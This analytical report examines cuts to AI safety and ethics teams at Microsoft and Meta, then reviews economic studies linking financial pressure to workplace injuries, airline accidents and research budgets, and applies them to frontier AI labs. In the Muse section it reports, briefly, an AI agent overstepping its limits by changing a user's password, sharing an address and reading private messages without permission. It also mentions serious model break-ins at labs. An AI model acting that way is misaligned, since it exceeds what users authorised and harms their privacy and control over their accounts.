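Outsiders would find it hard to tell what Google had chosen. DeepMind's accounts don't separate safety from other research, and staff who move from London to California could disappear from the British payroll without leaving the lab. If Alphabet dismissed alignment researchers in January 2027, the fall in salaries might not show until the accounts appeared in September 2028, combined with changes in everyone else's pay. A cut in their compute wouldn't appear at all, because the computers they use aren't on the UK company's books.

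## Microsoft and Meta: safety and ethics teams cut by profitable companies

DeepMind's safety teams grew while its parent company was laying people off, but Microsoft and Meta cut similar groups. In March 2023, Microsoft closed a team that checked its AI products for social harms. Meta disbanded one such team in 2022 and another in 2023, then cut its risk reviewers in 2025. Both companies were very profitable and could easily have kept these people. Most of the teams worked on fairness, privacy and misuse, which is closer to safeguards work than to alignment research.

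### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team turned the company's general AI principles into practical advice for the people designing its products. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft.

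John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the change to the team at a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressure hadn't changed. He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of its work moving into product teams. About five months later, the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating their team.

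The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, which Microsoft attributed to the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities", according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). But the team's seven people made up 0.07% of those layoffs. If we assume each cost $300,000 a year, the team cost $2.1 million a year. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If the team's objections delayed the gain of a single point by one week, Microsoft would lose about $38 million in revenue, enough to pay the team for 18 years. Executives who think this way will worry much less about the team's salaries than about its power to delay a launch.

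In one of its last projects, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, could imitate living artists so well that the results were hard to tell from their own work. The team suggested blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

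Microsoft also replied that its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI, was still active and that its total investment in this work was increasing. Its later figures support this. Two months after the closure, Natasha Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). The post confirmed that the ethics and society team was gone and promised more hiring, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Nguyen (2024) reports in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* that the total passed 400 in the second half of 2023. That increase was about seven times the number of people Microsoft laid off from the team in March.

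But the new staff may not have replaced the team's work. A former employee said that designers often couldn't see how to apply the Office's principles, and the team's job had been to show them how. Hiring more people to write rules wouldn't solve that problem.

Microsoft has since made product review routine. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, about ten every working day. It also records more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These numbers suggest that product review continued after Microsoft cut a team that specialised in it, but they don't show how thorough the reviews were or how often a reviewer stopped a launch.

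### Meta in a bad year and a better one

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics experts who looked for possible harms in Meta's products. Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's goals and would reassign most of its members, though it didn't guarantee everyone a new job (Fortune, 2022).

Of these cuts, this one happened in conditions most like a market stall. Meta's shares had lost about half their value since January, and the company had just announced its first year-on-year fall in quarterly revenue. ChatGPT didn't come out until that November, so the race to release chatbots can't explain the decision. Meta was still making a large profit, and the salaries of two dozen people barely affected it. The case suggests that a company can close an ethics team when growth stops even if it can easily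 afford to keep it, though one small team is not much evidence.

By November 2023 Meta was growing again, and it split up its Responsible AI team too. The team, formed in 2019, tried to make Meta's AI products safe and fair (McKay, *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*). Most members moved to the generative AI product division, and some to AI infrastructure (Newsio, *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*, 2023). Meta wanted to put more resources into generative AI (Verdict, *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI*, 2023). Meta representative Jon Carvill promised that the former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company (IBTimes UK, *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*).

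Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget two possible reasons for the split and said both could be true. The team may have contributed too little to revenue, or Meta may have wanted the team's members closer to its engineers. If Meta mainly wanted them near the engineers, it would probably have kept them on safety work in their new jobs. If it was unhappy with the team's contribution to revenue, their new managers would have had strong reason to give them ordinary product work.

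### Automated reviews and 600 lost jobs

In 2025 Meta changed who decides whether a product is safe to launch. Previously, a product team couldn't release an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Now an automated tool identifies the risks and sets requirements, and the product team confirms that it has met them. Engineers can judge risks themselves, and people review some projects by hand, including those with new kinds of risk, according to a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025).

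That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, mostly those of people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks (The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025)). Meta's chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, wrote that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable" and that the company would still meet its regulatory obligations.

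He may be right about routine cases, where a program can apply the same rule every time. His memo also shows that the law can do little to protect safety staff. Meta had to keep reviewing its products, but it didn't have to employ people to do it. The laws on frontier AI in California and the EU don't set staff numbers either, so as AI agents get better at testing models, labs could comply with far fewer safety staff.

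In the same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That was about 0.8% of its June workforce, which *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) gives as 75,945. The cuts affected FAIR, its long-established AI research lab, as well as product and infrastructure teams. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Bloomberg, *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster*, 2025).

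Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that Meta spared TBD Lab, a new group that included many of its highly paid recent hires, and encouraged laid-off employees to apply for other jobs at the company. Meta planned to invest $72 billion in AI that year, according to Fortune (2025). Two earlier reorganisations had also aimed to speed up work, and the one in May 2025 cut no jobs (Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025)).

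### Muse and the layoffs of 2026

Meta laid off around 8,000 people in May 2026 and transferred another 7,000. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff that the cuts would "offset the other investments we're making", according to Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees*. Advertising was doing well. IBTimes UK's *Meta To Cut 8,000 Jobs, Freeze Hiring Amid AI Push* gives a forecast of $243 billion for the year. But Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending, and the midpoint is $53 billion more than its 2025 AI investment. If each person laid off cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), the cuts would save $3.2 billion, or about 6% of the increase. A company with growing revenue can therefore still be short of money for staff if it chooses to spend enough on chips and data centres.

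It is not known how many of the 8,000 worked on safety. The original plan, Project OT, was much more drastic. Executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60% and having AI do much of their work, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Meta abandoned a second wave of cuts planned for November after employees rebelled, and while its AI agents were less productive than it had hoped. This shows that staff can sometimes stop layoffs, but these employees were defending their own jobs, not safety work in particular.

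Meta did expand its safety staff that June, when it hired the founders and employees of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses and built safeguards, but it let them go four months later. A spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Comparing Meta's safety headcount in May and November would therefore miss both the expansion and the cut.

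Between those two events, Meta released Muse, an AI agent that operates apps for its users. Meta had delayed it for several months over safety concerns. Then Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, released a similar agent that became popular in August. Zuckerberg decided that Muse was ready despite the risks because he feared losing a competitive edge, according to three people cited in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. In recent tests, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that it released Muse because of pressure from Instinct and cites the delay as proof that it took care.

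No direct evidence links the launch to the departure of the Virtue AI team less than four weeks later, and Meta didn't mention cost or a disagreement over Muse. Nat Friedman is a possible connection. Two of the team's three founders were due to report to him, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, and he was at the August meeting where Zuckerberg made the decision.

The delay was probably a much larger safety expense than any of these teams, though it wouldn't appear in a safety budget. Zuckerberg has argued that labs have a commercial reason to accept such costs, because users will reject AI that doesn't do what they intend (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). Muse is an early and imperfect test of that claim. It gave a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages, yet 1.8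 million people were using it daily by October. Users seem willing to tolerate some such failures, at least when they are rare and the product is new.

### Small savings and faster launches

| Cut | People affected | Kind of work | Company's finances | AI business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society, October 2022 | Team down to about 7, from a peak of 30; most moved within Microsoft | Product review and design advice | Profitable | Growing |
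| Microsoft, ethics and society, March 2023 | About 7 laid off | The same | Profitable | Growing |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | About 24, mostly for reassignment | Product review and ethics | Profitable, but revenue falling | No generative AI division yet |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Number unknown; moved to AI products and infrastructure | Fairness and safety of products | Profitable | Expanding |
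| Meta, risk organisation, October 2025 | More than 100 laid off | Privacy and integrity review | Profitable | Expanding |
| Meta, AI division, October 2025 | About 600 laid off | General AI research, products and infrastructure | Profitable | Expanding |
| Meta, Virtue AI team, October 2026 | Number unknown; left the company | Security testing and safeguards | Profitable | Expanding |

Both companies could afford all of this work. In most cases managers wanted to launch products faster, and a reorganisation moved the specialists closer to products or removed a step that slowed decisions. The other cuts came from company-wide efficiency drives. Teams that don't build or sell anything are vulnerable to these drives because managers who have to find savings can cut them without delaying a launch.

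Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere in a reorganisation in October 2022, before it laid anyone off. The remaining members said there were too few of them to carry out their plans, which must have made the team easier to lay off the following March. Someone watching only for layoffs would have noticed the loss of seven people and missed the much larger reduction before it. At a frontier lab, transfers out of the alignment team could be a similar early warning, even if the lab promises that everyone will continue their work elsewhere.

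Layoffs don't always reach safety and ethics teams. Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs in July 2026, the vast majority of them in Xbox and gaming (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done*). AI was one of Microsoft's main priorities that year, as it was at Alphabet when DeepMind's safety teams grew.

### How far this applies to alignment research

The teams in these cases were more likely to come into conflict with product managers than most alignment researchers are. A reviewer who finds a privacy problem a week before launch may delay the product, while research on how to supervise future models usually doesn't affect launch dates. A lab in a hurry to release products therefore has less reason to cut alignment researchers. Its main conflict with them is over access to chips, as it was at OpenAI.

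Product review can also continue after a company closes a team, because customers and regulators still expect it. Microsoft went on to review thousands of products, and Meta replaced its reviewers with a program. Alignment research has no such outside demand, so the work might stop if a lab closed its alignment team.

For that reason, the cuts at FAIR may be a better guide to how alignment research would fare than the cuts to ethics teams, even though FAIR wasn't a safety team. Like alignment research, much of FAIR's work was unlikely to lead to a product soon. Meta cut it while sparing and expanding TBD Lab, so long-term research of any kind may be at risk when a company is trying to catch up. But it is unknown how many of the 600 people worked at FAIR, and some may have worked on projects close to products.

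Microsoft and Meta also weren't founded to make AI safe. Anthropic's leaders say this is their company's purpose, and they would probably defend an alignment team for longer. But OpenAI was founded with a similar purpose, and it dissolved its Superalignment team while its sales were growing.

Most of these cuts came during a race, but an agreement to stop training stronger models wouldn't have prevented the Microsoft or Muse launches. Microsoft was rushing to sell models that OpenAI had already trained, and Muse ran on a model that Meta had released in April. A pause could even make this kind of competition worse, because new products would be one of the few ways left for a lab to get ahead.

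## Other industries: safety and research spending when money is short

Microsoft and Meta could easily afford the people they cut, so their cases are weak evidence about companies that are short of money. No frontier AI lab has been short of money for long enough to study, but economists have followed thousands of factories, airlines and research departments through good and bad years. Their best studies suggest that financial pressure makes research budgets less stable and workplaces more dangerous, though the effects on safety are mostly modest and in at least one industry a boom does more harm than a slump.

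### Injuries after a loss of cash

A company in financial trouble may also be badly managed, and bad managers probably have more accidents anyway. A simple comparison of rich and poor companies therefore proves little. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tried to get around this problem with US government injury records for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. Their basic model is

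injuries per hour worked = workplace effect + industry-year effect + state-year effect + β × company finances + error

The workplace effect accounts for anything permanent about a site, such as dangerous machinery, so the model in effect compares each workplace with itself in other years. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt didn't, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt. But cash balances and cash flow, which ought to matter at least as much, stopped predicting injuries once the model included workplace effects.

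Cohn and Wardlaw then examined three events that changed the cash available to some companies but not others. They compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Measured change in injuries | Change scaled to a large cash shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004, which let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply | Those whose owners had foreign profits | 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
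| Credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those whose owners had a lot of debt falling due | 2.8% more | 11.9% more |
| Oil price swings, 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil sites owned by oil companies | 2.2% fewer for each doubling of the price | 8.4% fewer |

The third column shows the paper's coefficients as percentages of the average injury rate. The last column shows the paper's effects scaled up to a change in yearly cash flow worth 14.6% of a company's assets, which is several times the size of the tax and credit shocks. These scaled figures are less reliable than the measured changes because they depend on estimates of how much cash each event gave or took away. The credit crisis figure of 11.9% also looks wrong, since the coefficient in the paper's text implies about 9%. One of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

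Each test has a weakness. The oil result depends on 150 workplaces at 19 companies. In the credit crisis, injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the shock. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only within the same industry, the tax holiday effect was no longer statistically significant in one of two versions of the test. Their best argument is that three events with almost nothing in common produced results in the same direction.

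Cohn and Wardlaw observed injuries, not safety spending, because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. They think such spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A company short of cash may refuse a safety investment that would pay for itself. The cuts seem costly, since Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each extra injury lowers a company's value by $99,000, through higher wages, insurance costs and lost working time.

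Lenders can also press a company to cut costs, since they gain more say over how it operates when it breaks a condition of its loans. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that this pressure makes workplaces less safe for ordinary employees.

An older study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it measured violations rather than injuries. A company can cut training or supervision in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule an inspector checks. If they are right, a clean compliance record is poor evidence that a company has protected its safety budget.

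### Missing a forecast by a cent

A company can be under financial pressure even when it has plenty of cash. In early 2005 eBay's share price fell 22% after its quarterly profit was one cent per share below analysts' forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers who fear a similar fall may push staff to work faster, or cut spending if no one will notice the effects that quarter.

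Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects workplace injuries, using more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They assumed that a company that met its forecast exactly, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, had probably strained to do so. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the median workplace in these companies had 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in other companies. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the increase at roughly 12%, within a range of 5% to 15%.

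Injuries rose most at companies where output per employee was unusually high or discretionary spending was unusually low. This fits the study's explanation, but discretionary spending is only a stand-in for safety spending, which company accounts don't show separately. The study's measure of pressure is also indirect. It counts a company that strained to meet its forecast and still missed as unpressured, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. A company with a sudden rush of orders may both meet its forecast and injure more people because everyone is busy, which would make the true effect smaller than the estimate.

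There were fewer extra injuries where outsiders made injuries costly for companies, as in heavily unionised industries, states with high insurance premiums for workplace injuries, and companies that relied on government contracts. Governments often reject bidders with bad safety records. Among later studies that used a similar approach, UCLA Anderson Review mentions one that found 10% more injuries at companies under attack from short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price), and another that found safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market. The new owners no longer have to meet quarterly forecasts, but they may also want a clean safety record for when they sell the company.

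### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a closer match for AI labs in one respect, because their worst failures are rare and harm customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model treats accidents as rare random events:

expected accidents = departures × e^(Xβ)

where X includes the airline's operating profit margin in the previous year, its average flight length and its experience. Using last year's margin prevents the cost of an accident from showing up as its cause.

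A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so better managers at some airlines are unlikely to explain it.

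The estimated effect differed greatly by airline size. When each airline was compared with itself over time, the same rise in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents for the smallest airlines in the sample, while large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that Rose couldn't rule out that the effect was the same across groups, so she also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. In those data the groups clearly differed, and large airlines reported more incidents in their more profitable years. But airlines may not report every incident, and careful airlines may report more than careless ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may have easier access to money, or that regulators leave them less freedom to cut safety.

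Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a summary by BYU, where Madsen works, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results deviated from its profit goal, in either direction. Airlines close to their target were therefore the most dangerous, as were the companies close to theirs in Caskey and Ozel's study. Rose's result, by contrast, implies that accidents should keep rising as profits fall. Both could be true if managers take small risks when they can still reach a target and stop when they can't, but Madsen's finding makes it harder to predict that the poorest company will be the least safe.

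### Mines that become more dangerous when prices rise

The clearest contrary evidence comes from US metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses swings in world metal prices, which a single mine can hardly influence, to show that higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules.

The explanation is opportunity cost, or what a mine gives up by being careful. Suppose stopping a machine for a day of maintenance loses ten tonnes of ore. At $1,000 a tonne, the maintenance costs $10,000 in lost sales, and at $3,000 it costs $30,000. A manager may therefore postpone maintenance when prices are high, even though that is when the mine can most easily afford it.

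Charles and colleagues also isolated price changes that gave mines more cash without making extra output more valuable. Injuries fell in those cases, as Cohn and Wardlaw would expect. So a lack of money makes mines less safe, but the opportunity cost of safety usually matters more in this industry. Safety can therefore suffer in a boom as well as in a slump.

### Which research budgets companies cut

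Alignment research is more like corporate research than like guard rails on a factory floor, because its results are uncertain and a company can stop funding it without causing an accident soon afterward.

Many executives are willing to make such cuts. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would reduce discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 78% would give up some of the company's economic value for smoother earnings. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, quotes Graham as surprised that they preferred such changes to the business over accounting adjustments. Research is convenient to cut because most of its cost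 reduces profit immediately, while its benefits come years later.

In the published version, *The economic implications* (Graham, 2005), 86% of executives, and 95% of those at technology companies, said that meeting earnings targets builds credibility with investors. 77% said it protects management's reputation. Only 40% mentioned bonuses, though people may be reluctant to admit to that motive. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Executives also said that survival takes priority over earnings targets once a company is in serious distress.

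The survey's main weakness is that it records what executives say they would do, not how much research they cut. But few people would falsely claim to be willing to damage their own company, so the true share of executives who are willing may be higher.

Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, tracked research spending at about 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms with good access to credit did relatively more research in bad years. The logic is the same as in the mines, since taking engineers away from production loses less output when orders are low. Firms short of credit cut research when sales fell.

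Their research spending also dropped sharply in recessions and didn't rise as much in recoveries. This pattern appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets to offer lenders as security. The study's weakness is that it counted a firm as short of credit if it had failed to pay its suppliers on time. Such a firm may have deeper problems, and its managers may have stopped believing in the research.

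Cash reserves can protect research from such swings. In a 2011 paper, Brown and Petersen studied US companies from 1998 to 2002, when young technology companies first raised a lot of money on the stock market and then almost none. They estimated that young companies used their cash to reduce the resulting volatility in research spending by about 75%. If a funding collapse would otherwise have cut research by 40%, a buffer of that size would limit the cut to 10%. Companies protect research this way because research budgets pay mostly for skilled people, who take knowledge with them when they leave and are expensive to replace.

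However, a company that values its research highly may save more for that reason, in which case an effect attributed to the savings is really due to the managers' priorities. A reserve also only helps cover a temporary shortfall. A manager who thinks the money will never come back has no reason to spend the reserve on keeping everything as it was.

### How a parent company divides its money

A division of a large company usually gets its money from headquarters rather than by borrowing from banks or selling shares. Headquarters divides the group's profits, and whatever it can borrow, among the divisions. Economists call this an internal capital market. It can fund a good project that outside investors don't understand, but it also exposes each division to losses elsewhere in the group.

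An oil company might earn $10 billion a year and spend $6 billion on oil and $4 billion on chemicals. Then the oil price falls and the company earns $5 billion, though chemicals are as profitable as before. If it could borrow freely, it would keep spending $4 billion on chemicals. If it can't, headquarters has to decide which spending to cut.

One theory, which the economist Jeremy Stein set out in 1997, is that headquarters picks winners. It knows its divisions better than a bank would and can move money to wherever the return is highest. New oil wells are a bad investment at the lower oil price, so under this theory the chemicals division should keep its $4 billion and the oil division should get only $1 billion.

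In a 1997 study, Owen Lamont found that after oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses significantly compared with other companies in the same industries. The cuts fell mainly on businesses that the rest of the company had been subsidising in 1985. The sample was only a few dozen divisions in a single year.

The study doesn't settle whether headquarters made a mistake. Oil companies may have had so much cash in the early 1980s that they funded weak projects until the price fall forced them to stop. In that case, headquarters was right to cut those projects but should have done it sooner. Either way, a division that depended on the parent's money was more exposed to cuts than one that covered its own costs.

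Cohn and Wardlaw used oil prices to test whether the idea applies to safety. When the oil price rose, injuries fell at oil companies' non-oil sites (a chemicals plant, for example), possibly because some of the extra money went to safety there. The effect was small, about 2% for each doubling of the price.

Lamont's result is most relevant to Google DeepMind if advertising income falls, because that could reduce the lab's budget even if its research was going well. If AI itself disappoints, both theories imply cuts, because DeepMind would be a subsidised division and no longer a winner. An individual safety team could still avoid them if executives thought it protected the whole group.

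### Short of cash or short of expectations

These findings concern different kinds of pressure, and they correspond to different parts of a lab's safety budget.

| Evidence | Pressure on the company | What suffered | Closest equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Less cash, more debt | Worker safety | Safeguards work and security |
| Rose | Lower profits | Passenger safety, mainly at small airlines | Safeguards work at a small lab |
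| Caskey and Ozel | A forecast barely within reach | Worker safety | Testing before a release |
| Graham and colleagues | A target at risk | Research and maintenance | Alignment research, outside contracts |
| Berman and colleagues | Falling sales and tight credit | Research | Alignment research at an investor-funded lab |
| Lamont | Losses in the parent's main business | Investment in other divisions | Any team at Google DeepMind |

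Anthropic would miss expectations long before it ran short of cash, because its reserves would cover several years of flat sales. It is now a listed company with analysts' forecasts to meet, so the studies of earnings pressure apply to it more directly than the studies of factories short of cash. Brown and Petersen's result is encouraging for Anthropic's researchers while those reserves last. But the reserves must also cover huge compute bills, unlike those of the young companies they studied.

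OpenAI is still private and has no public forecast to miss, but it has internal targets, a planned share offering and investors to impress. After sales missed an internal target, its president called for projects that pay off within six months, a response that would be familiar to the executives Graham studied. OpenAI also depends on outside finance, like the French firms whose research spending rose and fell with their sales. It will resemble those firms much more closely if investors refuse to fund it.

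If a lab's market stalled, earnings pressure would probably come first, while managers still hoped to hit their targets, and would threaten small budget items that could be postponed. If the targets became hopeless, that pressure might ease for a while, as Madsen's airlines suggest. A lack of cash would be a more serious threat later, and by then the lab might already be short of staff because it had put off replacing people who left.

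The mining study applies well to a growing lab, because a safety experiment loses a lab the most revenue when customers are waiting for chips, just as a stopped machine loses a mine more revenue when metal is expensive. It is therefore less surprising that OpenAI refused its Superalignment team's requests for compute during a boom.

### Small savings at an AI lab

Some of the companies in these studies spent enough on safety that a finance director looking for savings would notice it. Patterson-UTI, a drilling company that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements from 2001 to 2010, equal to 32% of its selling and administrative costs.

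A lab's safety payroll is tiny compared with its compute costs. The $0.4 billion a year assumed for safety staff in the stress test of Anthropic's accounts is about 0.6% of the company's compute bill. Persuading suppliers to postpone 1% of that bill would save more than dismissing all the safety staff.

Cutting safety staff would also do little to help Anthropic meet a quarterly forecast. Its share price and market value after the first day of trading imply roughly 18 billion shares, so each cent of profit per share equals about $180 million. Dismissing the entire safety staff would save $100 million a quarter, or just over half a cent per share, before tax and severance pay. In Caskey and Ozel's terms, this could turn a missed forecast into a met one only if the company was already within a cent of it.

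This is the best reason to expect labs to treat safety better than factories do. But it applies to deliberate decisions to save money on safety, and much of the pressure in these studies was less deliberate. Caskey and Ozel found that people were working faster as well as spending less. A lab that rushes a model through testing to rescue a quarter's sales might leave its safety budget unchanged but give testers less time for each model.

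### Failures that are hard to see

Companies under financial pressure let injuries rise, even though injuries are easy to count. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's study had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, and US law required many employers to log injuries. A manager who cut safety spending too far might notice within a year or two.

Serious accidents are much harder to learn from. US airlines in Rose's sample had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s. An airline with 50,000 departures a year would have averaged one every six or seven years, so it could have neglected maintenance for a long time without an accident. Statisticians would need roughly 850 accidents in each of two groups to distinguish a 10% difference in risk from chance. The frontier labs have disclosed only a handful of serious break-ins by their models, so no one could tell from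 the record if a cut to safety staff made such an event 10% more likely.

A visible failure can bring back safety funding, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026. Incident reporting, outside audits and insurance could have a similar effect before a disaster, just as high insurance premiums and government contracts were associated with fewer injuries at companies straining to meet their forecasts. Labs' reports would need checking, because the number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how carefully it looks for them.

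Alignment research has no accident rate to monitor. If a lab cancels a five-year project on supervising models smarter than its staff, the models it sells today will behave as they did before. The harm would appear years later in a different model, possibly at a different company, and would be hard to trace back to the cancelled project. Studies of research spending are therefore a better guide to alignment budgets than studies of safety spending. They are also more worrying, because managers who see no damage from a cut have no reason to reverse it when sales recover.
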